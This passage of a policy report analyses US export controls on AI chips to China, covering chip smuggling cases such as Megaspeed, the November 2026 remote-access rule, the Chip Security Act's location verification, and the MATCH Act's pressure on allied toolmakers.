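McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors the same at a meeting in 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* drew on minutes of the meeting, and The Low Down published parts of a purported transcript. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but it reported, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that DeepSeek paused a later fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. That report makes it likely that the meeting took place, though the transcript may not be accurate in every line.

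According to the transcript, DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham found the ratio reasonable for running models but too generous to Huawei for training, where one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

In November 2026 Tencent announced that its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint blamed American chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

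Companies have reasons to blame chips, since investors are more likely to excuse a chip shortage than poor engineering. But DeepSeek made its complaint about chips in technical papers as well as to investors, and the complaint is consistent with independent counts of Chinese computing power.

Evidence on the other side includes LongCat 2.0, a model that the delivery company Meituan trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham judged Meituan's account technically plausible and estimated that the final training run took about a month. LongCat performs well below the leading models, and Meituan has not disclosed how efficiently the chips ran. Still, Chinese chips can evidently train a large model from start to finish. Cunningham concluded that controls raise Chinese developers' costs and affect how they design models, but increasingly do not determine whether they can build them.

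### Do the controls slow China?

Arguments about the controls often treat whether they slow Chinese AI and whether the delay is worth the drawbacks as one question, though someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, complained that the government had never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure success (IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)). Without a stated aim, each side can choose its own measure, with supporters citing any Chinese delay and opponents citing any good Chinese model.

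The companies' complaints and the count of chips both suggest that the answer to the first question is yes. The lag of months between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence, because the two countries differ in more than chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch's estimate, and would have trouble paying for American-sized data centres even if they could buy chips freely. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much as Chinese ones and attributes the difference mainly to the shortage of chips, but low revenue could equally explain part of it. The researcher Nathan Lambert also calls the long-term contest between open and closed models more a matter of economics than of ability in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

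The efficiency objection is that Chinese laboratories, short of chips, have learned to do more with each one. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts partly attributed the laboratories' progress to this, and K3's modest training run supports them. Supporters of controls reply that a better method also helps whoever has more chips. If a discovery halves the computing power that a task needs, a laboratory with 100,000 chips can do what once took 200,000, but one with a million can do what once took two million and is still ten times ahead. American companies can also learn from Chinese methods fairly easily, because Chinese laboratories often publish their models.

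This answers the objection where the best model wins, but not where a model only has to be good enough. If a model needs a certain level of skill to plan a cyberattack, each gain in efficiency makes it easier for a smaller laboratory to reach that level, whatever its competitors have. Controls can then delay China from getting the ability but cannot prevent it permanently. The American Action Forum draws the same lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

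Limits on chip exports don't prevent distillation, which is a way to copy a stronger model's abilities by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation lets a laboratory skip some of the expensive experiments that produced the original. Osmonbekov reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

Distillation can help a developer follow another company's model but offers no obvious way to surpass it, and the distilled model may be worse than it looks. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking, and thezvi thought K3 was partly distilled and would do worse in practice than on tests. Developers that distill models also need chips to serve their customers. By November 2026, American developers were closing off access to their models as the Commerce Department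 restricted rented computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described both as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be difficult to tell which of the two restrictions contributed more.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

The simplest military argument for tighter limits, that they keep chips from going directly to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is weak because armed forces can do a great deal with few chips. At one byte per weight, K3 fills 2,800 gigabytes, so 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold a copy. China already has far more chips than that, and the PLA can use models that Chinese companies have published. IAPS cites dozens of PLA tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records that show interest in AI for command,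 surveillance, battlefield decisions and faked videos for psychological operations.

Supporters have a better argument, which is that the PLA depends on civilian companies. CNAS cites a Georgetown University study which found that, among organisations that had won several AI contracts from the PLA, nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. If the PLA gets its AI from such firms, slowing the whole industry also slows the military, and certifying the buyer of an H200 cannot separate the two. Some uses do need large numbers of chips, such as monitoring millions of cameras or running thousands of hacking agents at once. This argument justifies broad controls, but it also means accepting harm to ordinary Chinese businesses for a military benefit that nobody has measured.

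Even a lead of several months can be useful in cyber operations. If American models can find a type of software flaw half a year before Chinese ones can, defenders have half a year to repair it. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, so it evidently thinks access to the newest models matters. But the lead helps only if defenders use the time, and attackers who get access to the American models can use them too.

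The value of each month of lead also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Writing about K3, thezvi said the gap had become shorter in months but "the months are denser now". If AI systems take over much of AI research, as IFP expects, the country with more chips can run more of them, and a small lead might grow quickly. If progress stays steady or slows, China reaches each level a little later and the benefit of the controls is modest. Much of the disagreement over chip controls is therefore about how AI will develop, which data on past models cannot settle.

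Some supporters care about the lead mainly for safety. A laboratory that is nine months ahead can spend three of them testing a dangerous model and still be first, while one that is a few weeks ahead may feel it has to release the model at once. This argument works only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. American companies also compete with one another, and chip controls on China don't slow that race.

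Critics fear that the controls make the race more dangerous. If Beijing believes that Washington wants to hold China back permanently, it has less reason to share information about accidents or agree on limits, and more reason to cut corners. Crawford's talk of starving China is likely to reinforce that belief. In January 2026, China's foreign ministry described the chip restrictions as part of a coercive technology policy, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200. Participants in that debate worry about a foreign "chokepoint" that Washington can tighten at will.

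Supporters can answer that China was trying to make itself independent in chips before 2022 and would compete in AI under any American policy. They can add that a country short of chips has something to gain from an agreement, so the controls might push it to negotiate. The 2025 truce shows that the two governments can bargain while most of the controls stay in place, but it concerned tariffs, minerals and trade. An agreement on AI safety would require each side to trust what the other reports about its laboratories, and a dispute over chips seems unlikely to make that easier.

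## Smuggling, rented computing power and the Chip Security Act

By ChinaTalk's count, just over half of the computing power Chinese companies can use came from chips rented abroad or smuggled into China. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026, and some of it still is. Limits on Nvidia's sales to China do not stop either practice unless the US government can also find out where chips go and who uses them.

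### How restricted chips reach China

Nvidia's chips usually pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Manufacturers build them into servers, which they sell to distributors, data centres and cloud companies. Each reseller makes the final customer harder to identify. Before November 2026, the first sale could legally go to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a licence, but it was a crime to knowingly send the servers on to China or to lie about the real buyer from the start.

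*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China, and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

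Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is compatible with that range because it covers a longer period and counts a newer chip as several H100s.

Reporters have found only part of the smuggling. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites an investigation by The Information that identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Those deals total at least $800 million, enough to buy about 27,000 chips at $30,000 each.

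The criminal cases of 2025 were smaller still. In December, the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or roughly 1 percent of ChinaTalk's central estimate. In November, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that about 400 A100s reached China and that the group used as a front a company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property.

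### The Megaspeed case

A much larger case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia chips and is suspected of funnelling at least $7.5 billion worth of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Prosecutors are investigating whether it took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

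In December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) adds that Shao allegedly acted on Megaspeed's behalf. No court has ruled on these allegations.

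*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a different suspicion, that Megaspeed kept chips in its data centres and sold Chinese companies remote access to them. Shipping the servers to China would have been a crime that a location check might have exposed, whereas renting them out was largely permitted at the time and would have passed a location check. At $30,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 chips, so the share that Megaspeed shipped rather than rented out would noticeably change any estimate of smuggling.

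The case became a political scandal because of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who had an affair with Jensen Huang. American officials allege that she is a Chinese spy, an allegation China's foreign ministry calls groundless. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November. By 11 November no inquiry had found that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that company secrets had leaked, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

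Jensen Huang resigned the next day, but the board had rehired him by the time he appeared before Congress. House investigators questioned him privately for more than 11 hours, and two days later he testified publicly to the Senate committee. He said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information, had not believed she was a Chinese agent, and had received no warning about her from the government. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports him saying that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He said Nvidia's inspectors had got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

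Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. He replied that he had not lied, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He also told the committee he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. This defence is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if its customers smuggled chips on a large scale. But American export rules treat deliberately ignoring the facts as a form of knowledge, so Nvidia's legal position could depend on what its inspectors saw and when.

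### A small agency with a large task

BIS has to police this trade along with all other American exports that have both civilian and military uses, including those that might reach Russia, Iran or North Korea. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to CSIS. The Megaspeed case alone involves nearly 40 times that budget. CSIS wanted BIS to have more investigators and better data analysis tools. It also wanted American intelligence agencies to help BIS, as they had during the Cold War.

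BIS's workload has grown since then. It must check the certifications of H200 exporters, and since November 2026 it must process licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The new requirement exempts sales to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them, as Morrison Foerster explains. The licences let BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave. But Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that smugglers would probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

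### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, making BIS less dependent on investigators. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House version. The lobbying group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill, arguing that it would make the existing controls more effective. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

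The bill became milder as it advanced. The table compares Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the version that Huizenga proposed adding to the House defence bill in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
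| Deadline | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Exporters must report credible information | Commerce may require reports |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to alter how they work | The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement under certain conditions |

The June version covers data-centre AI chips classified under 3A090, the computers that contain them and close equivalents. It excludes gaming chips, ordinary central processors and network switches. It applies when someone exports a chip or moves it within or between foreign countries, so it would not cover chips already in a Chinese data centre or chips in the United States.

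Commerce could choose among several methods, and could set different ones for different regions and companies:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American or other trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, if it operates and repairs them itself;
- a "ping", a short message sent from a trusted server that the chip must answer;
- any other method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

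Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word "periodic" is a weakness in the bill. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. Rehman has no legal training, but Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed's boxes suggests that the concern is reasonable.

Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the checks could begin as late as December 2027. Stronger methods could take until the end of 2030, because the Act gives Commerce two years to study them and up to two more to require them.

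The waiver would be hard to use at present. Commerce would have to conclude that the checks unduly burdened American companies and did not serve national security. It would also have to find that other export control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips available in sufficient volume, and Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China.

### Finding a chip by the speed of light

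A ping can limit how far away a chip is because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose an exporter has said that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds:

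300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres

The chip must be within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The true distance is probably much shorter than 600 kilometres, because light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to respond. The check ignores these delays so that a faster connection cannot defeat it.

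A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in China can seem farther from Singapore than it is, but not closer. Having a computer in Malaysia answer for the chip would not help, because that computer lacks the key and would have to forward the request to China. The check fails if someone copies the key out of the chip.

A slow reply is harder to interpret. Under the formula, a chip that replies after 20 milliseconds could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China, but the delay may only be due to a busy network. Trusted servers therefore have to be close to the chips they check. Locations are hardest to verify near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within roughly one millisecond to rule China out.

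A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The server would then show only that the chip's location could no longer be confirmed, and by then the chip might already be in China. BIS could still use the failed check to decide which buyer to investigate and whose next order to block, which matters most for buyers that want to keep ordering.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has opposed building controls into its chips mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a hidden way into a chip, or a switch to disable it remotely, would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The June text addresses much of this objection because it does not direct Commerce to require any physical change to the hardware, a kill switch, or a feature that stops the chip outside a permitted area. A location check needs only a signed reply. But the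 software that produces the reply could contain flaws, and the text directs Commerce to study whether stronger checks would create new ones.

The second objection, which the Information Technology Industry Council also raised with Congress, is that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. Supporters answer that verifying chips could make them easier to export. Cotton predicted in his bill that shipments would be larger and faster and would reach more countries. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend looser rules for chips that carry the checks. Honest buyers would have a reason to accept the checks if the rules were loosened, but neither version guarantees that.

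Of the objections to mandatory tracking, China's suspicion of it has the clearest evidence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Requiring tracking by law would strengthen that suspicion, and Nvidia could lose sales that Washington has approved. That would be a drawback for those who want Chinese companies to stay dependent on Nvidia, but not for those who want fewer sales to China.

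Industry groups also doubted that the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

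Nvidia's own software supports Foster's position. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say then whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed it to help prevent smuggling. But customers can choose not to run the software, so it will mostly track honest ones, and there is still a case for a legal requirement.

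### Why renting escaped the controls

A location check cannot stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip stays in Malaysia. For years the export rules could not stop such rentals either. The rules govern the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rental customer sends in data and gets results back but never receives the machine. In 2009 BIS advised that selling time on a computer was not an export of the computer.

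Chips rented abroad are already the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. According to Rogelberg, SemiAnalysis expects the largest Chinese cloud companies to lease twice as much foreign data-centre capacity in 2029 as in 2026. Huang told the Senate that there was "largely no difference" between using a chip remotely and having it, and called remote access a "feature" of the earlier policy, not a loophole.

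Some American officials may have preferred renting to smuggling, because a provider can cut off a customer and may be able to see who the customer is. But a Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the finished weights and keep them even if the provider later ends its lease. Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, called the practice unacceptable in his opening statement, published in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

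### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Under the rule, anyone who exports an AI chip, or moves it within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

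The rule defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

This is less than a twentieth of the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1, so the rule covers far more than the largest training runs. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, though training one large model across them would be difficult.

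Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can refuse to let an operator have more chips, but it has less power over a service that uses chips the operator already owns. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and companies may challenge them.

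The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, where no chip has to cross a border. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that these data centres provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips. It attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to rent the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent, rather than Chinese AI development. Chinese companies probably rent less in the United States because American agencies can watch them more easily there, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Rogelberg cites.

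Congress has considered two bills on rented computing power. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control the remote use of a chip as well as its export. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced that June, is much weaker. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

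The defence bill that House leaders released on 8 December 2026 includes the Chip Security Act. The bill would also order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A statute would keep BIS from dropping its November rule, but it would close the remaining gap only if the licence requirement also applied to data centres in the United States.

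## The MATCH Act and the objections of allies

Tracking chips and restricting rentals would not stop China from making AI chips itself. It needs foreign machines to do that, and the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies sell to China, and repair there, many machines that American companies may not. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, another of the three chip bills in the defence bill, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American rules. If they missed it, the United States would apply those rules to their companies' machines itself.

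Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 with five cosponsors from each party. Two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, introduced a Senate version on 13 April.

### The bill as introduced

Baumgartner's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), set a timetable that would start on the day the Act became law:

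- within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and factories that the Act covers;
- within 90 days, they brief Congress on their talks with allies;
- within 150 days, they tighten American rules to cover the whole list, and tell Congress which allies have not done the same;
- once only, they may extend the allies' deadline by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply;
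- after five years, the Act expires.

To comply, an ally would have to ban sales of the listed machines to anywhere in China and stop its companies from supplying the listed factories or servicing machines there. The Act treats any friendly country that makes covered equipment, including components, as an ally, so Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's optics, would probably count along with the Netherlands and Japan.

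The departments would list a machine if China did not make it in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. The bill also named several tools, including all DUV immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, smooth features into silicon at very low temperatures. Restricting the lithography machines would end ASML's sales of the NXT:1980i to Chinese factories that officially make older chips.

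The bill covered any factory in China that makes advanced chips, and every site belonging to five companies: SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies, Yangtze Memory Technologies, Huawei and Hua Hong, a Shanghai foundry best known for older chips. It also covered Chinese toolmakers, companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms, and factories that one of them had once owned. Foreign companies' existing factories in China were exempt as long as they stayed foreign-owned, which would protect those of Samsung and SK Hynix but not any new factory they built there.

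If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would claim authority over its companies' products if they were made with American technology, contained any controlled American content (even one sensor), or contained even one ordinary chip, since that chip was presumably made with American tools.

The United States could lift these controls for an ally that later adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. BIS's rules would also be exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the agency could issue them without first asking ASML or anyone else for comments.

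### A spare part for a machine at SMIC

If an ASML immersion machine in a SMIC factory needs a new laser, the laser usually comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* At least one ASML engineer has to install it. Dutch rules largely allow this today, even at factories that make advanced chips.

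ASML could carry on for the first 150 days after the Act became law, or 240 with the extension. After that, it would need a licence for the repair and would be refused one, whether by the Dutch government, if it had matched the American rules, or by the American government, if the Dutch had not.

Buying the laser from Gigaphoton would not help. If Japan had matched the American rules, Japanese law would block the sale. If Japan had not, the United States would claim authority over the laser because it contains chips.

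A simple metal bracket might contain no chips or American parts and so fall outside the Act. But the machine would still be covered, and the Act defined servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who explained to SMIC's staff by phone how to fit the bracket would also need a licence.

ASML could defy the United States with the Dutch government's support. The civil fine would be modest, at most $2 million for a part worth $1 million. The larger threat is that the United States could cut ASML off from American technology or seize its American assets.

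It is much less certain that the machine would stop working. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all such tools would be inoperable within a year, and McGuire also thinks China probably could not keep its immersion machines running without ASML. ChinaTalk itself doubts that factories would halt, because most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and SMIC could hire them. Some already work for Chinese subcontractors. The House bill would have required a licence for their work as well, but American officials cannot enforce that inside a Chinese factory.

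Parts would be harder to replace than people. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply lasers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. SMIC could also stock up before the deadline or strip some machines to repair others. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows what would happen, but that losing ASML's machines could set back advanced chipmaking in China for years. China could not soon replace them with its own immersion machines if it makes only about five a year.

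### How the bill became milder

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 22 April, less than three weeks after Baumgartner introduced it. By then he had rewritten it as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The next table compares that version with the original House bill and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

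| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of tools and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply covered factories | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service machines there | Denial | Denial | Licence required, policy unclear |
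| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Named | Not named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | Not named |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

Of the changes, the removal of cryogenic etching tools from the bill drew the most attention. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make these tools. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the removal somewhat cosmetic, because existing controls already kept the tools from China. But it also explains that those controls apply to particular factories, so a Chinese company might still buy the tools for an older site. The original bill would have prevented such purchases, but the committee text allowed them unless officials chose to add the tools to the restrictions.

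Leaving out Huawei and Hua Hong made less difference than it appears to, because the committee text still covered any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, whoever runs it. The text also still covered SMIC and the two memory makers, by referring to an earlier defence law. But it no longer automatically covered factories that Huawei or Hua Hong use only for older chips, or companies whose only link to a covered firm was a joint venture or research agreement.

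Immersion machines appear to have stayed on the list. The committee text replaced the named tools with references to the Commerce Control List. One reference is to a category of lithography machines, and the text set aside one of that category's technical conditions. That condition is probably the one on how accurately a machine aligns layers, which the industry calls overlay, because the original bill covered immersion machines "regardless of overlay".

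The substitute made the rule on servicing harder to interpret. It required a licence for each repair but did not require BIS to refuse it, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the presumption of denial had gone. Another clause would make officials certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause just before it sets a presumption of denial for equipment sales. A strict administration could apply that presumption to repairs as well, while a lenient one could read the phrase as requiring only equal treatment for American and allied licences. The interpretation could decide whether the laser in the SMIC example gets fitted.

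The committee text also suggested ways for BIS to reach foreign engineers. BIS could use the existing rule against servicing illegally exported goods, as McGuire had proposed in November 2025. It could also remove the exemptions it gave the Netherlands, Japan and other countries in December 2024. The text would require BIS to write to the chief executives of the affected foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties.

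Another new clause protected American toolmakers by stating that the Act did not direct officials to subject American companies to controls that allied companies did not effectively share. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch might cite the clause as a reason to do nothing, although that would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

The committee approved the bill 36 to 8, after adopting another amendment from Baumgartner. Only two of the 22 measures it considered that day drew more opposition, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

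The House and Senate versions share a mechanism, and ChinaTalk describes them as identical in substance, but the Senate bill had no expiry date and made it easier for officials not to act against an ally. American controls would not extend to a country automatically. Officials would first have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security. The Senate bill also called for "positive incentives" to win allies over, but it did not specify any or provide money for them.

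The Senate bill defined more exactly when a Chinese machine is good enough to make a control pointless. Chipmakers outside China would have to be indifferent between the Chinese tool and the market leader's, and Chinese production would have to meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries of concern. McGuire put ASML's 2024 sales to China at 90 immersion machines. If that were all the demand, China would have to make about 68 a year (90 × 0.75), almost 14 times its present output. The Senate bill covered immersion machines regardless of the test's result, so the test would matter more for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are much closer to their foreign competitors.

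### The December text and the report of a delay

By July the bill was due to be added to the Senate's version of the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach all three, giving the leaders the last approval they needed.

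On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad. He said it might not make it into the defence bill without changes, in which case Congress might not consider it until 2027. Hours later, House leaders released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. The Act could now be delayed until 2027 only if Congress removed it from the bill or failed to pass the bill in time.

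The new text may also partly meet Gallego's objection. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the Act, but that it would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. This resembles an option in the April versions, under which BIS would restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with American components instead of claiming authority over the whole machine. The defence bill also presses allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

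Early news reports did not say which deadlines had survived. If the Act became law at the end of December with the committee's 240 days, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension. Chinese buyers could use that time to stock up. At the 2024 rate, ASML would deliver about 74 immersion machines to China over the full 300 days.

### The sponsors' case

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that without the machines covered by the bill "China can't make their own chips", and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026)). This overstates the effect of a ban on sales alone, since SMIC and others already own hundreds of foreign machines. The claim is closer to the truth for a ban on both sales and servicing, if the machines do depend on ASML. FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill because it would close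 the gap between American and allied controls. In an April report on how China obtains chip technology, the House Select Committee on China also recommended passing the bill (*Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*).

Supporters also want fairness for American toolmakers, which are barred from SMIC's advanced factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron work there. Sales figures for 2022 to 2024 from the House Select Committee on the CCP support this complaint. According to ChinaTalk, servicing in China brings in up to 25 percent of some allied companies' income. The figure is too high for ASML, whose entire business in China, including new machines, makes up about a fifth of its revenue.

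But American toolmakers would lose sales too, because the Act tightens the rules for them as well. They would benefit only if allies adopted similar controls. The committee's clause against one-sided controls suggests the sponsors understood this.

The sponsors also want a rule that no president can quietly undo. The Trump administration has banned and then released the H20, opened the way for the H200 and suspended the 50 percent rule, all without a vote in Congress. ChinaTalk writes that the Act would "carve" equipment controls "into stone". But the House version would expire after five years and would let BIS license exceptions under a presumption of denial. A president could also enforce the Act weakly or accept allied rules that fell short, but would need a new law to end the controls openly.

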